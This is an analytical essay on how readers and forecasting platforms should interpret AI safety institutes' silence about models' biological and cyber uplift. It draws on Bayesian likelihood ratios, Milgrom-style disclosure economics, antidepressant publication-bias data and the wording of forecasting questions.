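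Applying the rule means comparing how likely silence would be if the model were dangerous with how likely it would be if the model were harmless. People easily skip this comparison. They can explain almost any silence as a cover-up or as a lack of anything to report, and they may be right that their explanation makes silence likely. But if silence was 95% likely in both cases, it is no evidence either way.

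### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model gives large uplift. There is a 90% chance that an institute tests the model, whether or not it gives large uplift. If the model does give large uplift, the test detects it 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

Suppose first that the institute publishes 90% of its positive results but only 30% of its nulls, perhaps because it sees its job as giving warnings and has little staff time for writing up reassuring results. If the model gives large uplift, silence can arise in three ways:

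- No test: 0.10
- A positive result that the institute withholds: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.072
- A null result that the institute withholds: 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.126

These add up to 0.298. If the model doesn't give large uplift, the same three routes have different probabilities:

- No test: 0.10
- A false alarm that the institute withholds: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0045
- A null result that the institute withholds: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.5985

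These add up to 0.703, so the likelihood ratio is 0.298 ÷ 0.703, or 0.42. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by 0.42 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of about 15%. Silence has halved the estimate because this institute would probably have published an alarming result if it had one.

Now suppose that the institute publishes only 30% of its positives and 80% of its nulls, perhaps because it fears helping attackers. The two probabilities become:

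P(silence | uplift) = 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.640

P(silence | no uplift) = 0.10 + 0.90 × (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.3025

The likelihood ratio is 2.12, which raises the odds to 0.91 and the estimate from 30% to about 48%. The institute publishes nothing under a general halt, so silence is certain in both cases and the estimate stays at 30%.

| Publication policy | Chance of silence if there is large uplift | Chance of silence if there is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after silence |
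|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of positives, 30% of nulls | 0.298 | 0.703 | 0.42 | 15% |
| 30% of positives, 80% of nulls | 0.640 | 0.3025 | 2.12 | 48% |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

Silence doesn't change the estimate if the chance of a test doesn't depend on uplift and the institute publishes positives and nulls at the same rate. That rate can be 0%, as in the general halt, or 50% or 90%. This holds for any test that is better than guessing. When the rates differ, the quality of the test affects only how far the estimate moves.

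Silence also changes the estimate less when a test is less likely to have taken place. Under the policy that hides positives, it raises the estimate to 53% if the reader knows that a test took place, but to only 36% if there was a 50% chance of one.

Readers who start with different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A likelihood ratio of 2.12 raises one reader's estimate from 5% to 10% and another's from 60% to 76%. They can agree on the ratio, so arguing about it is usually more useful than arguing about their estimates.

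The assumption most likely to fail is that dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to be tested. Suppose the institute publishes half of its results of either kind, but developers grant access to 90% of harmless models and only 60% of dangerous ones. The probability of silence is then 0.70 for a dangerous model and 0.55 for a harmless one. The ratio is 1.27, and the estimate rises to 35% even though the institute has no bias.

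### Published nulls and narrow findings

A published null requires a test, a null result and a decision to publish. The institute can't tell a missed danger from a real absence, so the chances of a test and of publication are the same whether the null is right or wrong. Those chances cancel out of the likelihood ratio, which then depends only on the test's accuracy. If the test detects real uplift 80% of the time and correctly finds none 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, and the estimate falls from 30% to about 8%.

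If the test detects only 40% of real uplift, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63, and the estimate falls only to 21%. Both institutes might report no significant uplift in the same words, so a reader has to check the test conditions to know how reassuring the result is. Having only a week of access, or a model that still refuses questions, could plausibly account for a gap this large.

Narrow coverage has the same effect as poor detection. Suppose a model could help a novice with either of two stages of an attack, with equal probability, and the institute tests only one of them. A test that detects 80% of the uplift at that stage detects only 40% of the uplift overall. A reader estimating uplift across the whole attack should therefore use the 21% figure.

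A null result is also weaker evidence when the institute chose which result to publish. Suppose it runs two independent tests, each with an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model, and publishes one null whenever it gets any. It will then have a null to publish 36% of the time for a dangerous model and almost always for a harmless one. That null lowers the estimate to 13%, whereas a null from a single test would lower it to 8%. Two published nulls would lower it to about 2%, so a reader who knows that there were two tests should ask about the other one.

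A positive result moves the estimate much further than a null result does. If a test detects real uplift 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises a 30% estimate to 87%. But the result has to concern the same claim as the estimate. A report that a model can take over a simulated network is little evidence that it helps a novice grow a virus, except that strong models tend to be strong at many things.

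### Why economists treat silence as bad news

The publication rates in the example were arbitrary. Economists have tried to derive such rates from the interests of whoever holds the information, and their best-known result is that people should take silence as a very bad sign.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who knows some facts about a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. He can conceal facts but can't lie, because the buyer can check whatever he says. Milgrom proved that, if the buyer understands this motive, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which Grossman published in 1981.

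In a simple game, each seller has a product with a quality from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and can either prove the number or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by proving their number. The remaining silent sellers would have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 would speak up too. The average would then fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would also speak up. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, so buyers correctly treat silence as a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

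Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always show the buyer everything, so he never leaves the buyer with an impression worse than the truth. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses what to show is right on average, so if some impressions were better than the truth, others would have to be worse. None are worse, so every impression must match the truth. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

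He also studied a buyer who can absorb only a few of many facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning applies to a developer that has forty test results from an institute and puts three in its system card. Readers should treat the other thirty-seven as no more reassuring than the least reassuring of the three.

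### When there may be nothing to disclose

Unravelling depends on strong assumptions. In Milgrom's main model, communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom suggested modelling a case where the buyer can't verify what information the salesman has, but didn't do it himself.

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers a similar question about company managers, who often don't disclose forecasts that would affect their share price. According to *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), which summarises this work and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon, unravelling can fail when outsiders are unsure whether the sender has any information. Outsiders then can't tell someone who is withholding bad news from someone who has no news.

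In the five-number game, suppose there is a 50% chance that the seller doesn't know the quality and so can't prove anything. When a seller is silent, buyers have to allow for this possibility, in which the average quality is still 3. In equilibrium, sellers who know the quality prove a 3, 4 or 5 and hide a 1 or 2, so buyers should infer an average quality of about 2.6 from silence. That is mildly bad news compared with the starting average of 3, but much better than the 1 they would infer under full unravelling.

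AI testing resembles this version more closely, because a reader often doesn't know whether AISI had access to a model or whether CAISI finished its tests. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that in several disclosure models of this kind, unravelling fails when the sender can't prove a lack of evidence. Even a list of the AI models AISI had tested for biological uplift would remove some of this doubt.

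Disclosure costs also stop unravelling. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this point to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. If publishing is expensive, only senders with good enough news publish, so silence can mean a mediocre result as well as a terrible one. For biological uplift, the main drawback of publishing is the risk of helping an attacker, which is probably highest for the most alarming results. An institute can therefore withhold bad news even if it has no wish to make the model look good.

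### Whose incentives count

Developers have the motives most like the salesman's. A developer usually gains if the public thinks its model gives little uplift, so it has a reason to publish reassuring findings and withhold alarming ones. If a developer is known to have an institute's biology results but leaves them out of its system card, readers should raise their estimate of uplift. Missing cyber results are harder to interpret, because developers also sell models to people who defend networks, and a striking result can be good advertising.

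A developer may also avoid finding out how much uplift its model provides. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a 1985 argument by Matthews and Postlewaite that sellers may choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. A company worried about biological uplift could refuse an institute's test for the same reason. This motive is less plausible for a developer that runs extensive biology tests of its own.

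An institute has mixed incentives to publish alarming findings. They show that its work matters, but publishing them might endanger its access to the next model or give attackers ideas. AISI has named the models that did best in its simulated network attacks, so it seems fairly willing to publish alarming cyber results. If it tested a model and published nothing on cyber, the result may have been unremarkable, or it may have been too alarming for AISI to publish. Outsiders would need to know more about AISI's publishing habits to tell which. AISI is cautious about publishing on biology, so even an ordinary result there is likely to stay private.

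A ministry that promotes its country's AI industry would rather publish weaknesses in foreign models than in domestic ones. If it is also responsible for national security, it has another reason to withhold evidence that a domestic model is dangerous. If officials decided case by case what to publish, these motives would make silence about a domestic model mildly worrying. A ministry that wanted new powers over developers would have the opposite motive and might publish every alarming result it could find.

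Often more than one of these bodies can stop a report, and a single objection is enough. Suppose a developer would agree to publish half of all positive results and the government would clear 60% of them. If they decide independently, 30% of positive results reach the public. If each would let through about 90% of null results, roughly 80% of null results reach the public. These rates are close to those that raised the estimate to 48% in the worked example, even though neither body alone blocks more than half of the positive results.

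An institute can also have a reason to withhold good news. Jin and colleagues cite a model by Grubb in which a sender keeps quiet about a favourable result because publishing it would make a later silence harder to explain. If an institute publishes "no significant uplift" for five models in a row, its silence about the sixth will be harder to explain.

### How people read silence in an experiment

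Theory assumes that readers work all this out. Jin and colleagues tested the assumption with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, pairing them at random for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer gave the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, and the sender either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Receivers knew that every sender had the number, so the doubt that Dye studied didn't arise.

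Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time. They reported a 2 only 44.5% of the time, although the theory predicts 100%. When receivers got no feedback, they responded to silence by guessing about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by not reporting it.

Receivers guessed too high after silence, given how senders behaved. In a separate version with numbers from 1 to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.4, while the average hidden number was 2.6. Receivers understood that senders hid the lowest number, but they underestimated how often senders revealed the next ones up, so they thought silence might well conceal a middling number. Many people who made this mistake as receivers hid low numbers quite shrewdly as senders.

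Some participants did a final task with stakes ten times as high, and receivers still lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Showing people how often senders had reported each number didn't improve their guesses either. Telling them the true number after every round did help. By the last 15 rounds, the receivers who got this feedback had almost stopped guessing too high.

Nobody gets such feedback about uplift. A reader who dismisses a missing biology result may never learn what it was, or may learn only through a catastrophe. The experiment is therefore a reason not to be too relaxed about silence when a self-interested sender is known to have the facts, as a developer does when it writes its own system card. It doesn't show that people are too relaxed about CAISI's silence. A reader who assumed the worst from a general halt, as Milgrom's buyer does when a salesman is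 silent, would be too suspicious.

### What silence hid in antidepressant trials

In medicine, researchers have been able to check what unreported trials found. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Companies had to register these trials with the FDA in advance and submit the results, so the regulator had the full set. Turner and colleagues then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the companies when they couldn't find one.

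The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, meaning that the drug worked on the main measure chosen beforehand. Only one of those 38 went unpublished. Of the other 36, which the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished. The likelihood ratio for silence follows directly:

P(unpublished | not positive) ÷ P(unpublished | positive) = (22 ÷ 36) ÷ (1 ÷ 38) ≈ 23

A reader who gave a trial a 30% chance of an unfavourable result should have raised that to about 91% on learning that it was unpublished. The likelihood ratio behind this update is imprecise because it depends on a single unpublished positive trial, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 160. Even a ratio of 3 would have raised the estimate from 30% to 56%.

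Journals published 11 of the 36 unfavourable trials in a way that, in Turner and colleagues' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome. Nine of these articles omitted the disappointing main result. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's assessment. The drugs' average measured effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had turned them down.

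Reporting of unfavourable antidepressant trials later improved, but it still lagged behind reporting of positive ones. In an update to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants were published in a form that matched the FDA's conclusion, compared with 7 of the 15 negative trials. In the 2008 study, only 3 of the 36 unfavourable trials met that standard.

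A ratio of 23 would be far too high for most silences about AI. Drug companies had a direct financial interest in the results, and every trial in the sample was known to have taken place. AISI and CAISI don't sell the models they test, and they have legitimate reasons to withhold even harmless findings. The closest match in AI would be a developer that receives an institute's biology results and leaves them out of its system card. A ratio well above 2 seems reasonable in that case, but this is a judgement, because nobody has the data to estimate it. No public register of AI evaluations exists to allow the kind of measurement that the FDA's register made possible in medicine.

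### The British biology results of 2024

Nobody outside the two governments knows the real publication rates, so the ratio for any case is a judgement. Starting each case from the same 30% makes the sizes of the changes comparable, but 30% is not a measured figure for any of these models.

In their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI disclosed that UK AISI was withholding its biology findings. A reader can therefore rule out the possibility that UK AISI never ran a test, which other kinds of silence leave open.

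What weakens it is the likelihood that AISI would have withheld the results anyway, as it did for OpenAI's o1. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AISI had a blanket rule against publishing such results, and a 30% chance that it decided case by case at the rates that hide positives in the worked example. The calculation, with a test certain, is:

P(silence | uplift) = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

P(silence | no uplift) = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.225 = 0.77

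The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, which raises a 30% estimate to 33%. If a blanket rule and case-by-case decisions were equally likely, the ratio would be 1.3 and the estimate 36%. The missing results are probably slight evidence of uplift, with a ratio between 1.1 and 1.3.

The omission for o1 shouldn't be given as much weight as the first. If one rule explains both omissions, the second adds little evidence about uplift. The missing findings also may not have come from tests with people. AISI may have had only scores from testing the model on its own, and even the full results would then have left much of the question about novices unanswered.

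### The missing AISI test of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, so AISI had no pre-release finding to hide. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on whether Anthropic, or the American government, would have been more likely to keep the model from AISI if it gave large uplift than if it did not.

Suppose there was a 50% chance that American policy would block access whatever the model could do, and that Anthropic would otherwise have refused access to 10% of models with large uplift and 5% of the rest. The probability of a refusal is then 0.55 for a model with large uplift and 0.525 for any other, a ratio of 1.05, so a refusal raises the estimate from 30% to 31%. The estimate barely changes, even though Anthropic is twice as likely to refuse access to a model with large uplift, because the policy accounts for most refusals.

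However, the policy may have depended on the model, since AISI did get to test Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. If American officials were slower to clear models with stronger cyber abilities, a refusal would be more likely for a model that helps cyber attackers. A model's biology abilities probably mattered less, since the government's threshold for reviewing models concerns hacking.

I estimate that the likelihood ratio is between 1 and 1.3 for cyber uplift and very close to 1 for biological uplift. A reader who started at 30% for cyber uplift would therefore move to at most 36%. Other public facts deserve far more weight. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected organisations, and an earlier Mythos model had already completed AISI's simulated network attack, so a sensible estimate for cyber uplift would have been well above 30% before anyone heard about the refusal.

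### CAISI's silence since June 2026

CAISI has published no reports on American models since June, which is the closest real case to the general halt in the worked example. The White House has kept even its testing framework private. That document presumably contains procedures rather than test results, so officials seem to be keeping the whole programme quiet, not just its alarming findings.

Officials have made exceptions to the halt and might make more, since CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House makes it easy to clear a report they like. Suppose they would publish 10% of null results about American models and no positive results. With the other numbers from the worked example, the probability of silence is 0.98 for a model with large uplift and 0.91 for one without. The ratio is 1.08, so silence raises the estimated probability of large uplift from 30% to just under 32%.

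A ratio between 1 and 1.1 is therefore a reasonable judgement for any single American model released since the halt began. The ratio doesn't increase with the number of models. Ten missing reports are no more alarming than one, because the same instruction explains all of them.

If officials began to let CAISI publish half of its findings of no uplift from American models, but still none of its findings of uplift, silence about any other model would be about 1.6 times as likely if that model provided uplift as if it did not. A reader who had put the chance of uplift at 30% should then raise it to about 41%.

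## How would forecasting questions that rely on the institutes resolve?

Forecasting sites ask people for the probability of an event and later score their answers, so every question needs a source that settles what happened. If a question about uplift relies on AISI or CAISI, its resolution depends on what the institute publishes as well as on what the model can do. A forecaster who thinks a model has a 50% chance of giving large uplift might reasonably put the chance of an official report confirming it at only about 11%.

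### What happens when the source is silent

On Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, administrators resolve each question by its written criteria, which the site compares to a legal contract. A yes-or-no question can also resolve Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions failed. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts in either case.

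If an institute publishes nothing, how a question resolves depends on its wording. "Will AISI report by 31 December that this model gives novices large uplift?" resolves No, because it is clear that AISI did not report this. "Does this model give novices large uplift, according to AISI?" would more likely resolve Ambiguous.

Question writers have good reason to choose the first wording. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask for criteria that leave little room for discretion, and the site rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. In that time, an administrator can check AISI's website for a report but can't weigh all the evidence on biological uplift.

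The guidelines also recommend a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if somebody who could see the future could answer it definitively. A carefully defined uplift question passes because a clairvoyant could read the unpublished studies. But the administrator can't read them, so the question may resolve No even when the true answer is yes.

### Splitting the forecast into its parts

For a question that resolves No on silence, the forecast is a product of four probabilities:

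P(Yes) = P(uplift) × P(tested) × P(detected) × P(published in the required words)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model gives large uplift, an 80% chance that the institute tests it, a 70% chance that the test detects the uplift, and a 40% chance that the institute publishes the result in words that satisfy the question. Then:

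0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.112

These numbers are invented. If the test also gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, the total rises to 12%.

If a question resolves yes only when an institute publishes a finding of uplift, the forecast depends on the chance of publication as well as the chance of uplift. A forecaster who puts uplift at 50% and publication at 22% should answer 11%, as should one who puts them at 25% and 44%. With the same 22% chance of publication, even a forecaster who was certain of the uplift should answer only 22%. If the institutes stopped publishing, the forecast would fall to zero even though the model had not changed. A forecast of 11% therefore shouldn't be read as the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the model provides uplift.

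Forecasters' scores can also mislead. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, and lower is better. Suppose the model does give large uplift but AISI withholds the finding, so the question resolves No. Somebody who judged the model correctly and answered 90% scores 0.81, while somebody who wrongly thought it harmless and answered 10% scores 0.01. Over many such questions, the forecasters with the best track records on the site would be those who are good at predicting when findings will go unpublished.

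A No resolution is also weak evidence about the model. Under the likelihood-ratio method with the same numbers, it should lower the estimated probability of uplift from 50% to only about 44%.

### Real questions and their disputes

Few public forecasting questions name either institute as a source. One that does is *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. It is about whether AI will significantly help people with a high-school education create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats. It resolves Yes if any of five conditions is met by the end of 2029. The first is a clear statement, from AISI, its American counterpart or one of two other named sources, that AI has "materially lowered barriers" to creating such threats for people who are not experts.

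UK AISI came close to those words in its December 2025 Trends Report, where it wrote that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". A lenient resolver might accept that, but a strict one could object that risky research is not the same as a CBRN threat. Any of five conditions would resolve the question Yes, and another of them is a new regulation that cites the risk from non-experts. A government could pass such a regulation as a precaution, without any evidence of uplift. Traders put the probability of Yes at 70%, on very little trading, and that figure covers all five conditions.

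The question also names the "US AI Safety Institute", which has since changed its name twice. In June 2025, Manifold's *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump* resolved Yes because of the first change, although one commenter knew a member of a standards committee there who was still meeting and working as before. The creator later wondered whether to reverse the decision. In a Manifold question about the institute's funding, *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase*, the creator called CAISI "a clear successor" and kept the question going. Metaculus administrators try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent unless the question's terms prohibit it.

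Other questions have different rules for when no results are published. A Manifold question about whether AI models make it easier to obtain pathogens that could cause a pandemic, *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, resolves N/A (void) if nobody publishes a new study like the ones RAND and OpenAI ran in early 2024. The question's creator, who works for the biosecurity group SecureBio, also named two people to consult if the result was ambiguous.

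On Manifold's question *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, a commenter doubted that a developer whose model could do this would say so in specific terms. The creator replied that a statement about "extensive capacity" to help would be too vague for a Yes, but that rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would probably be enough. The formula includes the fourth probability because a developer could disclose an alarming result and the question could still resolve No.

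Questions that rely on developers have produced clearer answers, though not always better ones. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether OpenAI would rate one of its systems "High" or above for CBRN risk before safeguards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people that included the same question. The median forecast was 30%, and the answer was Yes. The survey's question about persuasion had no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

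Epoch AI thinks some forecasters were too sure that OpenAI would underreport its risks. Many also expected developers to withhold high scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and the median forecast was 62% when the actual score was 82%. These cases suggest that forecasters can set the probability of a developer publishing its results too low. But Epoch AI thinks the main error on CBRN risk was underestimating how much uplift models would give non-experts.

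The sharpest dispute was over ASL-3, an Anthropic risk level for models that substantially increase the danger of catastrophic misuse or show some autonomy. The Manifold question *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved Yes in May 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections that ASL-3 requires. Objectors quoted Anthropic's statement that the protections were "precautionary and provisional" and that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. One reply was that a model is ASL-3 if it has to be released with those protections. The resolution was within the rules because the question's creator had reserved the right to use his own judgement, but Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule the danger out.

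### Three wordings of one question

All three hypothetical questions below concern the claim that an AI model at least doubled non-experts' success rate or average score on a biological task compared with using the internet alone. They cover results published between 1 January 2025 and 30 November 2026.

A forecasting question could rely on one named institute, as in "Will AISI publish a study showing that an AI model at least doubled non-experts' performance? If it does not, this resolves No."

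**Any of several sources.** "Will AISI, CAISI, a developer or an independent research group publish such a study? If none does, this resolves No."

A forecasting question could include a "no determination" outcome. For example, it could ask, "Do AISI's published figures show that an AI model at least doubled non-experts' performance?" If AISI published too little to calculate this, the question would resolve "no determination" and nobody would be scored.

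| Wording | Result | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One named institute | No | AISI published an odds ratio of 4.7 but no success rates |
| Any of several sources | Probably Yes | Anthropic reported 2.53 times uplift for Claude Opus 4 |
| "No determination" allowed | No determination | AISI's figure is not enough to calculate the increase |

The first result could easily be wrong. An odds ratio of 4.7 means that success at least doubled if fewer than about 36% of the internet group succeeded. Writing a viral recovery protocol is hard for non-experts, so their success rate may well have been below that. A hurried administrator might also misread the odds ratio and resolve Yes.

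The second wording depends on Anthropic's own trial. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, an article on forecasting dangerous capabilities, Anthropic considered the 2.53 figure low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out ASL-3. Anthropic did not explicitly state the participants' background, so the administrator would have to decide whether they count as non-experts.

The first and third questions would resolve the same way if they named CAISI instead of AISI, or asked about a particular model such as GPT-5.5, because there is no published uplift figure in either case. Only the second wording could then resolve Yes, and the figure would have to come from the developer or a private evaluator.

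### What each repair costs

Counting more sources makes it more likely that at least one publishes a finding, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If five groups independently test a model that provides no uplift, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 23% chance that at least one reports uplift. One positive study settles the second question regardless of how many find no effect, so Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on its main measure, would not change the resolution.

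A better question would require the administrator to weigh the studies against each other, which takes expertise. Even the trial's null result needs interpreting, because the administrator would have to decide whether a trial of mid-2025 models settles a question about newer ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), SecureBio and RAND researchers found that the mid-2025 models had often given participants wrong advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

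Judgement also makes results less predictable. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes how two betting sites disagreed about whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket decided that it was, and Kalshi essentially refunded its traders. The term "significant uplift" leaves far more room for disagreement than "performance" does.

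For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the answer. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper* (2026) says that the institute shares its findings with companies, British officials and allied governments, so a council member might have access to secret results. But AISI would have strong reason to forbid that person from answering Yes, because the answer would disclose the finding it had withheld.

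If a question resolves on developers' own reports, the company under test can influence the answer. It can choose its own threshold, describe a result vaguely or, as OpenAI did with persuasion, drop a category. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to write forecasting questions about developers' safety commitments, many of which proved too vague. But developers publish uplift results for named models and AISI doesn't, so a question that excludes developers' results may have no usable evidence.

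A "no determination" outcome is the most accurate way to treat an institute's silence, but it leaves many forecasts unscored. With the earlier numbers, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 40% chance of publication for every result, 12% of such questions would resolve Yes, 20% No and 68% would be void. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A* generally advises against voiding questions, except where the criteria provide for it from the start. It often recommends resolving an unclear outcome to a percentage instead, such as 75% Yes. For uplift questions, that would mean scoring forecasters against the resolver's own guess.

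Voiding unanswered questions doesn't remove the effect of selective publication either. In the example just given, 38% of the questions that get an answer resolve Yes. If the institute published 20% of its positive results and 60% of its null results, only 17% would resolve Yes, even though the models would be equally dangerous.

Metaculus has a format that at least separates forecasts of whether AISI will publish a study from forecasts of what it will report. In a "conditional pair", people forecast one question twice, once assuming that another question resolves Yes and once assuming that it resolves No. For example, they could forecast whether AISI will report at least a doubling, assuming that it does or does not publish a human uplift study in biology by a given date. If AISI publishes no study, Metaculus annuls the forecasts that assumed it would, but still scores the forecasts of whether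 it would publish.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided most of the publication problem by asking about a particular study. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* explains that Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, while working on its trial. Forecasters predicted the result of that trial, so they didn't have to guess whether anyone would run one. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. AISI could allow the same kind of forecast by announcing an uplift study in advance and committing to publish its main figure whatever the result.
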